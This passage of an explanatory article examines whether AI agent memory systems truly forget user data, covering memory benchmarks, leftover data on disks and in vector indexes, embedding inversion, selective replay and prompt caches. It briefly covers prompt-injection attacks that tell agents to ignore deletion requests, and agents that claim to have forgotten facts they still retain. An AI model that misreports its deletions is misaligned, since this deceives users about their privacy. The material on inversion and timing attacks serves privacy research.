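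- **Attack robustness:** the share of attempts to extract the forgotten fact that fail after the request. The attempts include telling the system to ignore earlier deletion requests and asking it to confirm a guess.

For efficacy, preservation and attacks, the system scores 1 if it produces the correct result after the request to forget and also passes the matching control question, and 0 otherwise. For attacks, passing the control means that the attack worked when nobody had asked the system to forget. Replacement questions, which ask about the new value, have no control and are scored on their own.

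The overall score is √(efficacy × robustness) × √(preservation × relearning), so a system scores zero if it wipes its whole memory or forgets nothing.

The strictest measure is the request pass rate. A request passes only if the system correctly answers every question about it and all three preservation questions for that conversation. The best result was 2 requests out of 135, or 1.5%.

In the table, the first figure in each pair is for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna and the second is for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. All figures are percentages except those in the last column. "Full context" means a model that reads the entire conversation without memory software, and "naive RAG" means a system that stores every turn and searches for similar ones.

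| System | Retention | Forgetting efficacy | Preservation | Attack robustness | Requests passed, out of 135 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 84.4 / 75.0 | 26.8 / 53.6 | 73.3 / 46.0 | 27.6 / 32.9 | 0 / 1 |
| Naive RAG | 75.9 / 72.8 | 14.7 / 12.5 | 67.3 / 64.7 | 12.9 / 11.8 | 0 / 0 |
| LangMem | 50.4 / 92.0 | 37.9 / 40.6 | 20.0 / 74.0 | 25.6 / 35.7 | 0 / 2 |
| mem0 | 89.7 / 87.9 | 8.5 / 17.0 | 80.0 / 86.7 | 4.7 / 12.6 | 0 / 0 |
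| A-MEM | 80.4 / 73.2 | 33.0 / 29.5 | 59.3 / 54.0 | 24.7 / 21.2 | 0 / 0 |
| LightMem | 92.9 / 94.6 | 17.9 / 12.9 | 88.0 / 94.0 | 18.0 / 10.4 | 0 / 0 |
| SimpleMem | 93.3 / 90.6 | 16.1 / 17.9 | 82.7 / 84.7 | 18.7 / 20.0 | 0 / 1 |

Five of the six memory systems were also tested with a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, and passed no requests.

The pass rate makes the systems look somewhat worse than they are. Requests average about 13 questions each, so a system with an independent 90% chance of getting each question right would pass only about a quarter of requests. But the systems also did badly on individual questions. The highest efficacy was 53.6%, from DeepSeek with the full conversation, partly because it refused to answer some questions. Of its 81 preservation failures, 66 were replies that it didn't have information nobody had asked it to forget.

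LangMem, which can delete memories during a conversation, had the best overall score, 31.0% with DeepSeek. Full context scored 28.5%, close enough to count as a tie. Deletion is off by default in LangMem, so the researchers had to enable it. LangMem can delete only the notes that its search retrieves, and this worked less well as conversations grew. With GPT-5.6-Luna, its efficacy fell from 66.7% in the shortest conversations to 21.9% in the longest.

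LangMem's preservation score with that model is low partly because it retained only about half the target facts even in the control version, and a fact it never stored can't count as preserved.

### Why replacing a fact works better than deleting it

Replacement was the only type of request that every system handled fairly well. With the two stronger models, each system gave the new value at least 61.9% of the time. When a user says they now prefer Italian restaurants, a system can pass this test by storing the new preference and retrieving it later, which is what memory software is built to do. It can pass without deleting the old preference, and the systems usually didn't delete it. No system scored above 30.5% for resisting attempts to extract the old value.

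With plain deletion, the system has no new fact to retrieve, so it has to find the old fact and any paraphrases and remove or suppress them. Requests to delete a whole category or period were the hardest because they involve many scattered memories, and only LangMem and full context ever exceeded 30% on them.

Among the memory systems tested with GPT-5.6-Luna, A-MEM performed best on requests to forget one fact (46.2%) or several (52.0%). A-MEM cannot delete notes, but it can rewrite an old one when a related message arrives, so it sometimes overwrites a fact when a user asks it to forget that fact.

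With GPT-5.6-Luna, mem0 answered only 19 of 224 efficacy questions correctly, and at least 13 of those were about facts that users wanted replaced. It correctly answered at most six of the roughly 200 questions about facts they wanted removed, and none when the request was to forget a single fact.

### Is it fair to test mem0 without calling its delete function?

BEMULA sends each system the deletion request as an ordinary message and records how the software responds, without ever calling `delete()`. A developer could object that this bypasses the tool mem0 provides for deletion, so a low score doesn't show whether that tool works.

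The objection is right about what the score means. BEMULA tests whether a system recognises a request and acts on it, while Chen and colleagues tested whether a deletion, once started, reaches every copy. A system can fail either test and pass the other. But BEMULA's approach is realistic for many users, because they have only the chat window and no reason to look for a delete button if the agent replies that it has forgotten something.

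The mem0 result may also describe an older design. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* gives no version number, but it describes software that selects whether to add, update or delete a memory, as mem0 did before April 2026. If the researchers tested that version, mem0 could delete memories during a conversation but seldom did, whereas the current `add()` cannot delete them.

Developers can get around this by giving the agent `delete()` as a tool, and Mem0 offers a connector that lets agents delete their own memories at a user's request. BEMULA didn't test that arrangement, which might be much better at recognising what Mara wants. If the connector calls the same `delete()` in version 2.2.1 of the open-source package, each successful deletion would still copy the text about her clinic into the history table.

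## Deleted vectors that stay in the database file

Mem0's history table is designed to keep deleted text, but the vector index's file keeps it because hiding old contents takes less work than removing them. The same is true of disks and databases, so a deleted memory can survive at all three levels.

### What used disks still contain

When a computer deletes a file from a hard disk, it normally removes the entry that says where the file is and leaves the contents until something else needs the space. In the early 2000s Simson Garfinkel and Abhi Shelat, two graduate students at MIT, bought 158 used disks for less than $1,000 to see what previous owners had left on them. According to MIT News' *MIT researchers uncover mountains of private data on discarded computers*, 129 of the disks worked, and only 12 of the 158 had been properly wiped. Previous owners had made little or no attempt to erase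 28 of the working disks, including one that apparently came from a cash machine in Illinois and held a year of transactions. About 60% of the disks had been formatted before sale, but the Windows format command only read each block to check that it worked, and one formatted disk still had more than 5,000 credit card numbers.

Garfinkel advised overwriting every block, but this is less dependable on solid-state drives because flash memory cannot replace data in place. A drive can write to a single page but can erase only a whole block, typically 64 to 256 pages. When a program overwrites a file, the drive's controller writes the new version to a fresh page and updates its map. The old page keeps its contents until the controller erases the block.

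For *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (2011), Wei, Grupp and colleagues took drives apart and read the chips directly, using equipment that cost $1,000 to build. They found up to 16 old copies of some files. They also tried 13 published protocols for overwriting a single file, and none worked every time. On the solid-state drives, between 0.01% and 75.7% of the file survived. The drives' built-in erase commands did better, but only four of the seven drives whose results the team could check erased themselves reliably. One reported success even though all its data was intact.

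Newer drives reclaim deleted space more aggressively, which makes recovery harder. But the old contents can still turn up in other devices. For *In Search of Lost Data*, Schneider, Lautner and colleagues (2025) examined 614 USB drives sold as new and found somebody else's data on 75 of them, probably because manufacturers had reused memory chips from discarded devices. The researchers chose very cheap promotional drives, so the 12% rate is weak evidence about better ones.

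### Deleted rows in a database

A database does much the same thing inside its own files. Deleting a row usually marks it so that queries skip it. Once a page has no live rows left, the database can add it to a list of free pages and reuse it later. Until a new row overwrites the old one, anyone who opens the file with the right tool can read it. Overwriting might take minutes in a busy database but months in Mara's, which gains a few sentences a day.

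In *Threats to Privacy in the Forensic Analysis of Database Systems* (2007), Stahlberg, Miklau and Levine found that several real database systems preserved remnants of deleted data in their indexes and transaction logs as well as in their tables. A transaction log is the running record that a database uses to recover from a crash.

Compacting a database can leave many deleted rows recoverable. *Database Image Content Explorer* (2016), which presents a forensic tool, describes a test with two PostgreSQL tables of 20,000 rows each. The testers deleted 1,000 rows from each table and ran PostgreSQL's defragmentation command. The tool could still find 16 of the deleted rows in the table where they had been scattered, and 854 in the table where they had been next to each other. At 85 rows to a page, 1,000 neighbouring rows fill about a dozen whole pages, and the database probably did not need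 to overwrite pages it had just emptied. The command also left behind extra copies of live rows, 1,134 in the first table and 182 in the second.

### Clear, purge and destroy

The US standards agency NIST publishes SP 800-88, a widely used guide to wiping storage. The current edition, Revision 2, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), became final on 26 September 2025. The public draft of July 2025 defines three methods.

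| Method | What happens to the data | Whom it stops | Can the device be used again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Software overwrites every location a user can reach, or resets the device | Someone using the device's normal interface | Yes |
| Purge | A dedicated erase command, the destruction of an encryption key, or a physical technique puts the data out of reach | A state-of-the-art laboratory | Usually |
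| Destroy | Someone burns, melts or otherwise ruins the device | A state-of-the-art laboratory | No |

Clearing may miss data on a flash drive, because the drive has spare cells that users cannot reach. Mara also has no access to the physical disk, because she rents her server. Chandramouli and Hibbard say in the draft that cryptographic erasure may be the only practical way to purge data from cloud storage.

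They require that encryption be on before the sensitive data is first stored and that every copy of the key be destroyed, including backups. The changes NIST (2025) lists for the final edition include more detailed guidance on destroying keys and advice on when keys managed outside the device are acceptable.

All three methods are meant for whole devices. Removing one person's records from a disk that stays in use is partial sanitisation, which the draft advises against when there is an alternative, because data may have spread to other areas. However, if a device encrypts each portion with its own key, destroying a key erases only that key's portion.

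### Why vector indexes hide deleted items

Searching for memories related to "heart appointments" would be slow if the database had to compare the query's embedding with millions of stored vectors. Most vector databases use a shortcut called HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), which links each vector to a limited number of its nearest neighbours to form a graph. The bottom layer contains every vector, and each layer above it contains a smaller sample.

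A search starts in the top layer and keeps moving to the linked vector closest to the query until no neighbour is closer. Then it drops down a layer and continues from there. The first moves cover long distances and the later ones are short. Search time grows roughly with the logarithm of the collection's size, so a million vectors take about twice as long to search as a thousand.

Searches follow links from one vector to another. If the database just deleted the vector for Mara's clinic, other vectors would have links that led nowhere, and searches might no longer reach some of them. To remove it properly, the database has to find every vector that linked to it and choose new neighbours for each. Soft deletion avoids this work by letting searches pass through the vector but leaving it out of their results.

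Soft-deleted vectors have a measurable effect on searches. *Ghost Vectors* (Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues, 2026) tested this on an index of 1,000 vectors built with FAISS, a search library from Meta, using queries close to 50 of them. An average query took 672.7 distance calculations both before and after those 50 were soft-deleted. When they were actually removed, the average fell to 669.9, and query time fell from 34.8 to 33.3 microseconds. The paper suggests that an outsider could use this difference to tell whether a deletion was real. That risk seems remote, since the outsider would need timings from before the deletion and would have to detect a gap of 1.5 microseconds.

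### How to turn a vector back into text

A thief who copies Mara's OpenClaw folder can read the passages directly, because the database stores each one next to its embedding. The thief would need to decode an embedding only if the text were gone but the embedding remained.

A vector has plenty of room for detail. The embedding model in *Ghost Vectors* produces 768 numbers of four bytes each, or 3,072 bytes, whereas "Attends cardiology clinic on Tuesdays" is 37 characters long. The numbers are arranged for comparing meanings, so nobody can read the sentence off them directly. But the attacker can run the embedding model on any text and see how close the result comes. Vec2Text, the program Chakraborttii and colleagues used, works by making guesses and correcting them:

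1. Beforehand, its developers embed a large collection of texts and train one model to write a text from its vector. They train a second model, the corrector, to improve the first one's attempts.
2. Given a stolen vector, the first model writes a guess, perhaps "She visits a heart hospital every week".
3. The program embeds the guess and subtracts the result from the stolen vector. The difference indicates how the guess is wrong.
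4. The corrector reads the guess, both vectors and the difference, and writes a new version.
5. The program repeats steps 3 and 4, keeping the versions whose vectors are closest to the stolen one.

If *e* is the stolen vector, *E* the embedding model, *C* the corrector and *x*ₜ the guess after *t* rounds, each round computes

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *C*(*x*ₜ, *e*, *E*(*x*ₜ), *e* − *E*(*x*ₜ)).

Decoding the vectors takes little compute. In the experiments, a single round took 30.7 milliseconds per record and achieved 98.4% of the quality that further rounds could reach. At that speed, one graphics card could decode a million vectors in about eight and a half hours.

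### What *Ghost Vectors* recovered

For the main test, Chakraborttii and colleagues embedded 5,000 Wikipedia articles, each cut to 512 characters, and loaded them into FAISS and two vector databases, ChromaDB and Weaviate. They then deleted 10% of the records and looked at the files.

In ChromaDB, queries no longer returned the 500 deleted records, but the folder stayed the same size. The index file still contained all 500 vectors, practically identical to the originals.

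FAISS was a different case because its basic HNSW index has no delete function, and trying to remove a vector produces an error. The researchers chose some vectors to treat as deleted, so the test confirms that the feature is missing, which developers can also learn from the error message. An application that needs deletion has to build a new index without the unwanted items.

The evidence for Weaviate is weaker. The researchers couldn't read its file format and recovered no vectors. Its files grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletion, which could mean that Weaviate kept the old vectors and added deletion marks, or that it logged the deletions first and would clear the vectors later. The paper's summary cites all three systems as evidence that deleted vectors persist, but only the ChromaDB test recovered vectors after a real deletion.

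The researchers then ran Vec2Text on vectors from several kinds of text. ROUGE-L, in the third column, measures overlap in wording on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Deleted text | Records | ROUGE-L | Details recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 500 | 0.207 | Not counted |
| Wikipedia biographies of living people | 98 | 0.185 | 25.5% of names, 46.4% of places |
| Short invented clinical records | 1,000 | 0.085 | 49.9% of surnames, 28.0% of diagnoses, no dates of birth |
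| Long invented patient histories (Synthea) | 1,000 | 0.290 | 100% of age and gender markers |
| Real intensive-care notes (MIMIC-III) | 100 | 0.005 | Almost nothing |
| Text embedded with an OpenAI model | Not given | 0.020 | Almost nothing |

### Why a score of 0.2 can expose a name

ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both the original and the reconstruction, though not necessarily side by side. If that series has *L* words, precision *P* is *L* divided by the number of words in the reconstruction, and recall *R* is *L* divided by the number of words in the original. The score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

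Suppose the deleted memory is "Mara Lind attends the cardiology clinic in Leeds every Tuesday", which has ten words. One possible ten-word reconstruction is "Doctors once treated Mara Lind for an unspecified heart complaint". It shares two words with the original in order, so *P*, *R* and the score are all 0.2, and it reveals who she is and roughly what is wrong with her. Another ten-word reconstruction, "Visitors admire the old harbour in summer and early autumn", also scores 0.2 because it shares "the" and "in", but it reveals nothing about her.

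A low score can therefore mean a serious leak or none. In the short clinical records, the attack recovered half the surnames at a score of only 0.085. But Vec2Text writes fluent sentences whatever it receives, and these overlap with the original by chance. It still scored 0.073 on the Wikipedia vectors after the researchers had added enough noise to leave nothing of the original. Vec2Text can thus reach about a third of the headline score of 0.207 without any information from the vector.

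Counting recovered names is a better test. As a check, the researchers gave Vec2Text 200 vectors of pure noise. The outputs often included a person's name, but never the surname of a real entry in the test data. The researchers also recovered at least one name or place from nine of the 50 deleted Wikipedia records whose names and places appeared nowhere in the remaining data. Within the database, only the deleted vectors could have supplied these details.

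### How well the attack would work on Mara

The attack requires the raw files, so someone who can only query the database or chat with Mara's agent can't recover anything from a soft-deleted vector. A dishonest employee of her hosting company could get the files, and so could anyone who found them in a misconfigured storage account.

The attacker also needs a decoder that matches the embedding model. The paper claims otherwise, but its test with three other models doesn't show this. The test used those models only to judge how similar texts decoded from the original model's vectors were to the source. It didn't decode the other models' own vectors. When the researchers tried a model that the decoder didn't match, OpenAI's, the score was 0.020. If Mara's agent used an OpenAI embedding model, this version of the attack would have failed. That protection may not last, because the paper cites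 newer methods that don't need training for a particular embedding model.

The decoder also had an advantage with the 98 biographies because it was trained on text like Wikipedia's, and their subjects are public figures whose names may have been in the training data. The clinical records are better evidence on this point because the patients were invented, though programs that invent patients tend to give them common names, which are easier to guess.

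The decoder failed on real medical notes. Chakraborttii and colleagues attribute this to the decoder rather than to any loss in the vectors, and they have some evidence for that. After they trained it on 43,324 medical examples and made it consider more candidates, the score on intensive-care notes rose to 0.232. But some of the training examples came from the same collection of notes, so part of the gain could come from stock phrases. The paper doesn't report how many names the improved decoder recovered.

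The perfect scores deserve the least weight. The Synthea histories are computer-generated and highly regular, and a gender marker has few possible values, so a decoder that learns these patterns can fill in much of a history. The paper also reports recovering the right identity from 99% of deleted face embeddings, using a classifier that compared each deleted vector with the remaining photographs of the same 158 people. This shows that the vectors were intact, but an attacker would need other labelled photographs of a person to identify them this way. A 100% score on tissue samples came from a choice between two classes, where random guessing would be right half the time.

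Mara's memory is a short, plain English sentence, closer to the biographies than to a doctor's shorthand. An attacker with a matching decoder might well learn that she sees a heart specialist. If the text includes a name, the attacker has perhaps a one in four chance of learning it.

### How long deleted vectors last

Chakraborttii and colleagues describe the risk as indefinite. This is correct for the FAISS index, where the vectors stay until somebody builds a new index. Their experiment can't establish it for databases in general, because they read the files after deleting the records but didn't measure how long the vectors remained. They acknowledge that some systems physically remove deleted vectors later, in batches. In those systems the exposure lasts until the next cleanup, unless the file has already been backed up or stolen.

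Whether deleted vectors stay in the file therefore depends on the product, and the paper doesn't test most products. It proposes Qdrant and Pinecone for future work and has no results for Milvus or pgvector. Running a cleanup also doesn't guarantee erasure. The pgvector extension stores its vectors in PostgreSQL, where the 2016 test found deleted rows in pages that the database had already emptied. On a solid-state drive, old versions of those pages could survive even longer.

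How long a deleted vector stays in the file matters legally because Article 17 of the GDPR requires erasure "without undue delay". A cleanup soon after the request might meet that requirement, but keeping the vector for years probably would not. The paper also says that the European Data Protection Board's guidelines 05/2019 require erasure to be verifiable, irreversible and extended to backups. Those guidelines cover requests to remove search engine results about a person, so they are a poor authority on database files.

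The paper's use of American law is also doubtful. The researchers consider a leak meaningful once 20% of identifying details are recovered, and describe this as consistent with the Safe Harbor rule in HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Safe Harbor has no percentage threshold. It requires an organisation to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, before it can treat health records as de-identified. If anything, this strengthens the paper's case, because under Safe Harbor even one recovered surname would be too many.

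### Epoch key rotation

The paper's remedy is a form of cryptographic erasure called epoch key rotation. Each user has a separate 256-bit key, which the system stores away from the index, ideally in dedicated hardware. An epoch is the period during which one key is in use. When Mara asks for deletion, the system takes these steps:

1. It encrypts the vectors to be deleted with her current key.
2. It creates a new key for anything she stores afterwards.
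3. It destroys the old key.
4. It signs a record of the event, made from her user number, the old and new epoch numbers and the time.

Encrypting 500 vectors took 2.5 milliseconds. Afterwards the researchers recovered no personal details, and the ROUGE-L score was exactly zero. Encrypted data should look like noise, which scored 0.073, so the lower score is probably because the decoder produced no usable text. Random bytes read as four-byte numbers give infinity or an invalid value one time in 256, so about 95% of 768-number vectors would contain at least one such value. The protection comes from the encryption, which better decoding cannot undo as long as the key is gone.

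A more serious weakness is that the system, as specified, encrypts Mara's vectors only when she asks for deletion. It needs readable vectors for searching, so they are on the disk unencrypted until then. Chandramouli and Hibbard's draft says not to rely on cryptographic erasure in this situation. A solid-state drive would write the encrypted version to a new page and could leave the plain one where it was. Encrypting a vector at the last moment and throwing away the key achieves about the same as overwriting it with random numbers, and it has the same limits.

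The researchers concede part of this in their discussion of limitations: an attacker can still decode vectors copied before the rotation. But their comparison with other methods is inconsistent. They give a full rebuild of the index the same failing score as soft deletion because an attacker could have copied the old file first, but they don't apply that test to key rotation, which would also fail it. Encrypting each vector before writing it to disk would meet the objection, though the system would then have to decrypt vectors in memory to search them.

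Everything else depends on destroying the key. A key deleted from an ordinary SQLite database can remain in the free pages, like any other deleted row. An intruder with full control of the server might also copy the key from working memory before the rotation. The paper recommends storing keys in hardware that isolates them, or overwriting the memory that held the key. Even then, it is hard to check that the key is gone. Wei and colleagues noted that nobody can confirm this by taking apart a drive that encrypts everything.

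The signed record proves only that the operator recorded a rotation for Mara at a certain time and that nobody has altered the record since. An operator who kept a copy of the key could produce the same signature, because nothing in the record depends on the vectors or on the key's destruction.

Rotation also leaves the encrypted vector in the graph, where it now points in a random direction. After the deleted vectors were encrypted, searches found 90.4% of the true ten nearest results, down from 100%. To restore accuracy, the database has to remove the old nodes and relink their neighbours, which soft deletion was meant to avoid. Rotation covers only the vectors it encrypts, so a summary that mentions Mara's clinic would stay readable unless the system had recorded the summary's source.

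## Running sessions and caches that still carry a deleted fact

Deleting every file and backup that mentions Mara's clinic would not remove that information from a session her agent is already running. *Forgetting Without Restarting*, published in September 2026, determines what is needed to remove a fact from a session without restarting it.

### How one sentence spreads through a session

The paper divides a session into steps. At each step the program takes in outside input, such as a message or a tool result, and the agent's state changes. Imagine a session of 40 steps in which Mara mentions the clinic at step 31. At step 32 the agent replies that it will keep Tuesdays free. At step 34 it plans her week around the appointment. At step 37 the program replaces the older conversation with a summary, in which the model writes that she has a medical commitment on Tuesdays. Her message may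 now be gone from the context, but the plan and the summary still contain what she told the agent.

The KV cache carries the fact less visibly. It stores the model's intermediate results for each word, and in every layer after the first, those results depend partly on the words before it. The results for "keep Tuesdays free" therefore depend partly on "cardiology". If the program cut Mara's sentence out of the cache, traces of it would remain in the results for the text that followed.

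Deleting the stored memory would keep OpenClaw's note about the clinic out of the next prompt, but the conversation in that prompt would still mention the clinic.

### A twin that never heard about the clinic

*Forgetting Without Restarting* defines forgetting by comparing the agent with a hypothetical twin that went through the same session but never received the fact. Forgetting is exact if the agent's state is now identical to the twin's. If the model picks its words partly at random, the two only have to behave alike, within a small tolerance. An agent that doesn't mention the clinic but still avoids Tuesdays fails this test. An agent that forgets more than the deleted fact also fails, because the twin remembers everything else.

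Write *R*ₜ for the agent's state after step *t*, *o*ₜ for what it takes in at that step, and *F* for the combined work of the model and the program. Then

*R*ₜ = *F*(*R*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ).

The fact arrives at step τ, and the session has reached step *T*. The twin receives the same input at every step, except that its input at step τ lacks the fact.

Before step τ, the two agents start from the same state and receive the same inputs, so their states are identical and the real agent can keep its own. It can keep nothing from step τ onwards, because each step reads the whole state left by the previous one, so any later output might depend on the fact. The program cannot rule this out unless it can tell which words the model used to produce each output. Ohrimenko's rule for deleting chat messages has the same consequence in an ordinary chat.

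The agent therefore has to recompute steps τ to *T*, which is *T* − τ + 1 steps. In Mara's session that is 40 − 31 + 1 = 10 steps, whereas a restart would repeat all 40. If she had mentioned the clinic at step 2, the agent would have to redo 39 steps, only one fewer than a restart.

The paper proves that no exact method can guarantee to reach the twin's state at step 40 in fewer than ten runs. The proof allows a method to read any saved state or run the next step. None of the saved states from step 31 onwards belongs to the twin, and each run moves the twin forward by only one step, so all ten steps from 31 to 40 must be run. This is a worst case, since a fact that left the later states unchanged would need no replay.

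### Selective replay

The paper's method, selective replay, needs a lineage record that the program keeps as the session runs. When a request to forget arrives, the program takes these steps:

1. It looks up the fact in the lineage record and finds the message or tool result that it came from.
2. It finds the step at which that source first entered the session, here step 31.
3. It lists everything that followed from the source, such as the plan and the summary.
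4. It goes back to the last checkpoint before that step and cuts the KV cache off there. A checkpoint is only a note of a position in the cache, so it takes up very little space.
5. It repeats each later step with the fact removed from the input, and the model writes new replies, plans and summaries.

If the last checkpoint were at the end of step 25, the program would repeat 15 steps instead of ten, but the result would be the same. During the replay, the program can either repeat tool calls that only read data or reuse the recorded results of those calls. It simulates calls that have consequences, so the agent doesn't book the same appointment twice.

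The guarantee depends on three assumptions:

- **Repeatable output:** the model gives the same output for the same input, or the program fixes the source of randomness.
- **Unchanged inputs:** once the program has removed the fact, the later inputs are the ones the twin would have received.
- **No lasting outside effects:** the agent has not done anything after step τ that the program cannot reverse, such as sending an email.

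Security software could make the request instead of Mara. Attackers sometimes hide instructions for an agent in a web page, and the software may detect them only after the agent has read the page and built them into its plans. The software could then pass the hidden text to selective replay, even though the user never saw it.

### What the usual ways of forgetting left behind

The researchers built 280 test sessions from three public collections. LongMemEval supplied facts about users, ToolSandbox supplied identifiers returned by tools, and AgentDojo covers office, banking and travel tasks. In each session the fact appeared after a clean start, and the model then used it in at least one answer, summary or plan. After the request to forget, the agent received a new task. Some tasks gave it a reason to use the fact, such as a request for an appointment near the user's home.

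The table gives the results for the main model, Llama 3.1 8B. A leak means the fact appeared in the agent's answer, a tool call or a saved memory. Action distance measures how much the agent's tool calls differed from those of a restarted agent that never received the fact, with 0 meaning no difference.

| Method | Leak rate, LongMemEval | Leak rate, ToolSandbox | Leak rate, AgentDojo | Action distance |
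|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.37 |
| Delete the stored memory | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.37 |
| Tell the agent to forget | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| Remove the source, keep what followed from it | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Remove the source and what followed from it | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Erase the exact wording and rebuild the session | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
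| Selective replay | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Restart without the fact | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The agent leaked the fact exactly as often after the stored memory was deleted as when nothing was done. This was bound to happen, even with a stronger model, because the deletion didn't touch the session, but the experiment shows how high the leak rate was. On ToolSandbox, 98% of these leaks were in the parts of a tool call that determine where an action goes, so the fact affected what the agent did.

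Removing the source message did little to stop the leaks because the agent's own summary and plan repeated the fact. Removing those as well stopped the leaks, but the agent still acted differently from a twin that had never seen the fact, because the twin would have had a summary and a plan to work from.

The researchers also tried cutting only the fact's own words from the KV cache, in 30 sessions from each collection. The agent still leaked the fact in 13% of AgentDojo sessions, 63% of LongMemEval sessions and 93% of ToolSandbox sessions. Its actions were further from the twin's than if it had forgotten nothing (0.47 against 0.38), probably because the gap damaged the state the model was reading.

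Telling the agent to forget looks fairly effective in the table, and perfect on AgentDojo, where the task never called for the fact. The researchers therefore tried six prompts in the same session: an ordinary task, a direct question, a prompt to think aloud, a question about what the agent had been told to forget, a request to list what it knew, and a sentence to complete. In every one of the 30 sessions from each collection, at least one of these prompts drew out the fact. Asking what the agent had been told to forget worked by itself in at least 87% of sessions, which is unsurprising because an instruction to forget something has to name it.

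Selective replay leaked nothing under any of the six prompts. If its assumptions hold, it leaves the agent in the same state as a restarted one, so this result mainly confirms that the program worked as designed.

### The revoked preference

All these leak rates count a leak only when the fact is found in text. A further test checked whether a fact could change an agent's actions without appearing in its words.

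Suppose Mara tells her agent not to order from Halden, a pharmacy where her cousin works. Later she withdraws the preference and asks the agent to forget it. The next week she asks it to order from either Halden or another pharmacy that is about as good. If the agent picks the other pharmacy, it will tell her only that the order is on its way. Searching that message for Halden or the cousin would find nothing, whether or not the old preference determined the choice.

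The researchers set up 30 such situations, each with two nearly equivalent providers and a revoked preference against one of them. They ran each situation twice, swapping the order of the providers so that a habit of picking the first option would cancel out. Then they counted how often the agent avoided the provider the user had once ruled out.

That count means little without a baseline, because an agent that doesn't know the preference will sometimes choose the other provider anyway. The baseline agent, which had never received the preference, avoided the provider 32% of the time when given the same choices.

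| Method | Avoided the provider | Difference from the baseline | Stated the revoked reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100% | +68 points | 0% |
| Delete the stored memory | 100% | +68 points | 0% |
| Tell the agent to forget | 100% | +68 points | 0% |
| Erase the exact wording and rebuild the session | 100% | +68 points | 0% |
| Remove the source, keep what followed from it | 80% | +48 points | 0% |
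| Selective replay | 32% | 0 | 0% |
| Restart without the preference (baseline) | 32% | – | 0% |

All seven rows would pass a text search, but only selective replay led to the same choices as the agent that had never seen the preference. Erasing the exact wording had produced no leaks in the earlier test. Here it was no better than doing nothing, because the model had paraphrased the preference in its notes, and a note such as "use the other pharmacy" has the same effect as the original sentence.

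The researchers then made the task easier by adding the provider's name to the list of words to erase. Rebuilding the session with the longer list lowered the rate to 35%, statistically indistinguishable from the baseline. Removing only the source left the rate at 80%, since the summary survived. Erasing words can therefore work if it covers every derived text and somebody knows all the words in advance, but people who withdraw a preference rarely know how the agent has paraphrased it.

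The paper overstates one of these figures when it says that agents acted on the revoked preference in 80% of episodes after the source was gone. They would have avoided Halden in 32% of cases anyway, so the preference accounts for 48 percentage points, which is still a large effect. The effect was also easiest to detect in this test because the two providers were nearly equal. If Halden had been much cheaper, an old preference might have mattered less.

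### Costs and limits

Selective replay recomputed an average of 133 tokens (pieces of words) per session, against 1,235 for a full restart. Most of that reduction is possible without the new method, since a restart that reused the ordinary cache up to the point where the fact arrived recomputed only 202. Selective replay recomputed fewer than that because half the later steps in these sessions didn't depend on the fact, and the test program had information about which ones. When every later step depended on the fact, selective replay and the restart with caching recomputed the same number of tokens.

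Knowing which steps were unrelated made more difference to speed, because a model reads old text much faster than it writes new text. When all the later steps were unrelated, selective replay typically took about 3 to 4 seconds, compared with about 12 for a restart.

The three models in the experiments, with 7 or 8 billion parameters each, were far smaller than the leading models of 2026. Derived text also leaked deleted facts with Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, and replay also worked, but the paper doesn't report the revoked-preference test for those two. A stronger model might follow an instruction to forget more reliably, or it might be better at inferring the fact from what remains.

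The sessions were also scripted, so every later user message was the same whether or not the agent knew the fact, whereas real people react to what an agent says. If Mara's agent asked at step 32 which clinic she attends and she answered "the one in Leeds", her twin session would contain neither the question nor the answer. Selective replay would keep her answer unless it recognised the answer as part of the fact, and the new session would start with a clue to the deleted fact. The paper acknowledges that its guarantee doesn't cover human messages that would have been different if the agent hadn't known the fact. The guarantee also doesn't cover facts that a model learned in training.

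### Prompt caches at the model's host

The researchers ran their models on their own graphics card, so they could cut the cache wherever they liked. Mara uses a hosted model and cannot do that, but she can change how her agent behaves without it. A host reuses a cached entry only when a new request begins with exactly the same text. If her agent sends a conversation that no longer mentions the clinic, the host cannot reuse the part of the old entry that mentions it. That part could still be disclosed for as long as the entry exists.

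Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* and OpenAI's developer documentation give time limits for cached data.

| Host | How long entries last | Where they are | Who can reuse them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and later | At least 30 minutes or 12 hours, at most 24 hours | May be encrypted in storage attached to the graphics processor | The same organisation |
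| OpenAI, earlier models | Typically 5 to 30 minutes depending on model and setting, at most 24 hours | The same | The same organisation |
| Anthropic | At least 5 minutes or 1 hour after the last use, then deleted "promptly, though not immediately" | Memory only | The same organisation, or on some platforms the same workspace |
| Google, Gemini models on its cloud platform | At most 24 hours after writing | Memory, with encrypted storage for the overflow on some models | The same project |

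Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lets customers clear the cache by hand, so Mara would have to wait for the entry to expire. Anthropic resets the expiry timer each time the entry is used. If her agent kept sending the old conversation every few minutes, the entry could last as long as the session, so she would first have to end the session or remove the deleted fact from it.

Customers can avoid creating cache entries. Google lets them turn caching off for a whole project, or turn off only the encrypted storage. With OpenAI's newer models, developers can choose a mode that caches only what they mark in the request. Google doesn't support customers' own encryption keys for the encrypted storage, so a customer couldn't erase that data early by destroying a key.

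These limits apply only to the cache. Google's Interactions API, for example, stores prompts and responses by default so that an application can continue a conversation later, and turning off caching doesn't change that setting.

### Finding out what someone else sent

Cached prompts get faster responses, so anyone who can time a response may be able to tell whether the prompt was cached. If a host shares its cache among all customers, a stranger could guess the text of Mara's prompt, send it, and infer from a quick reply that somebody had sent the same text recently.

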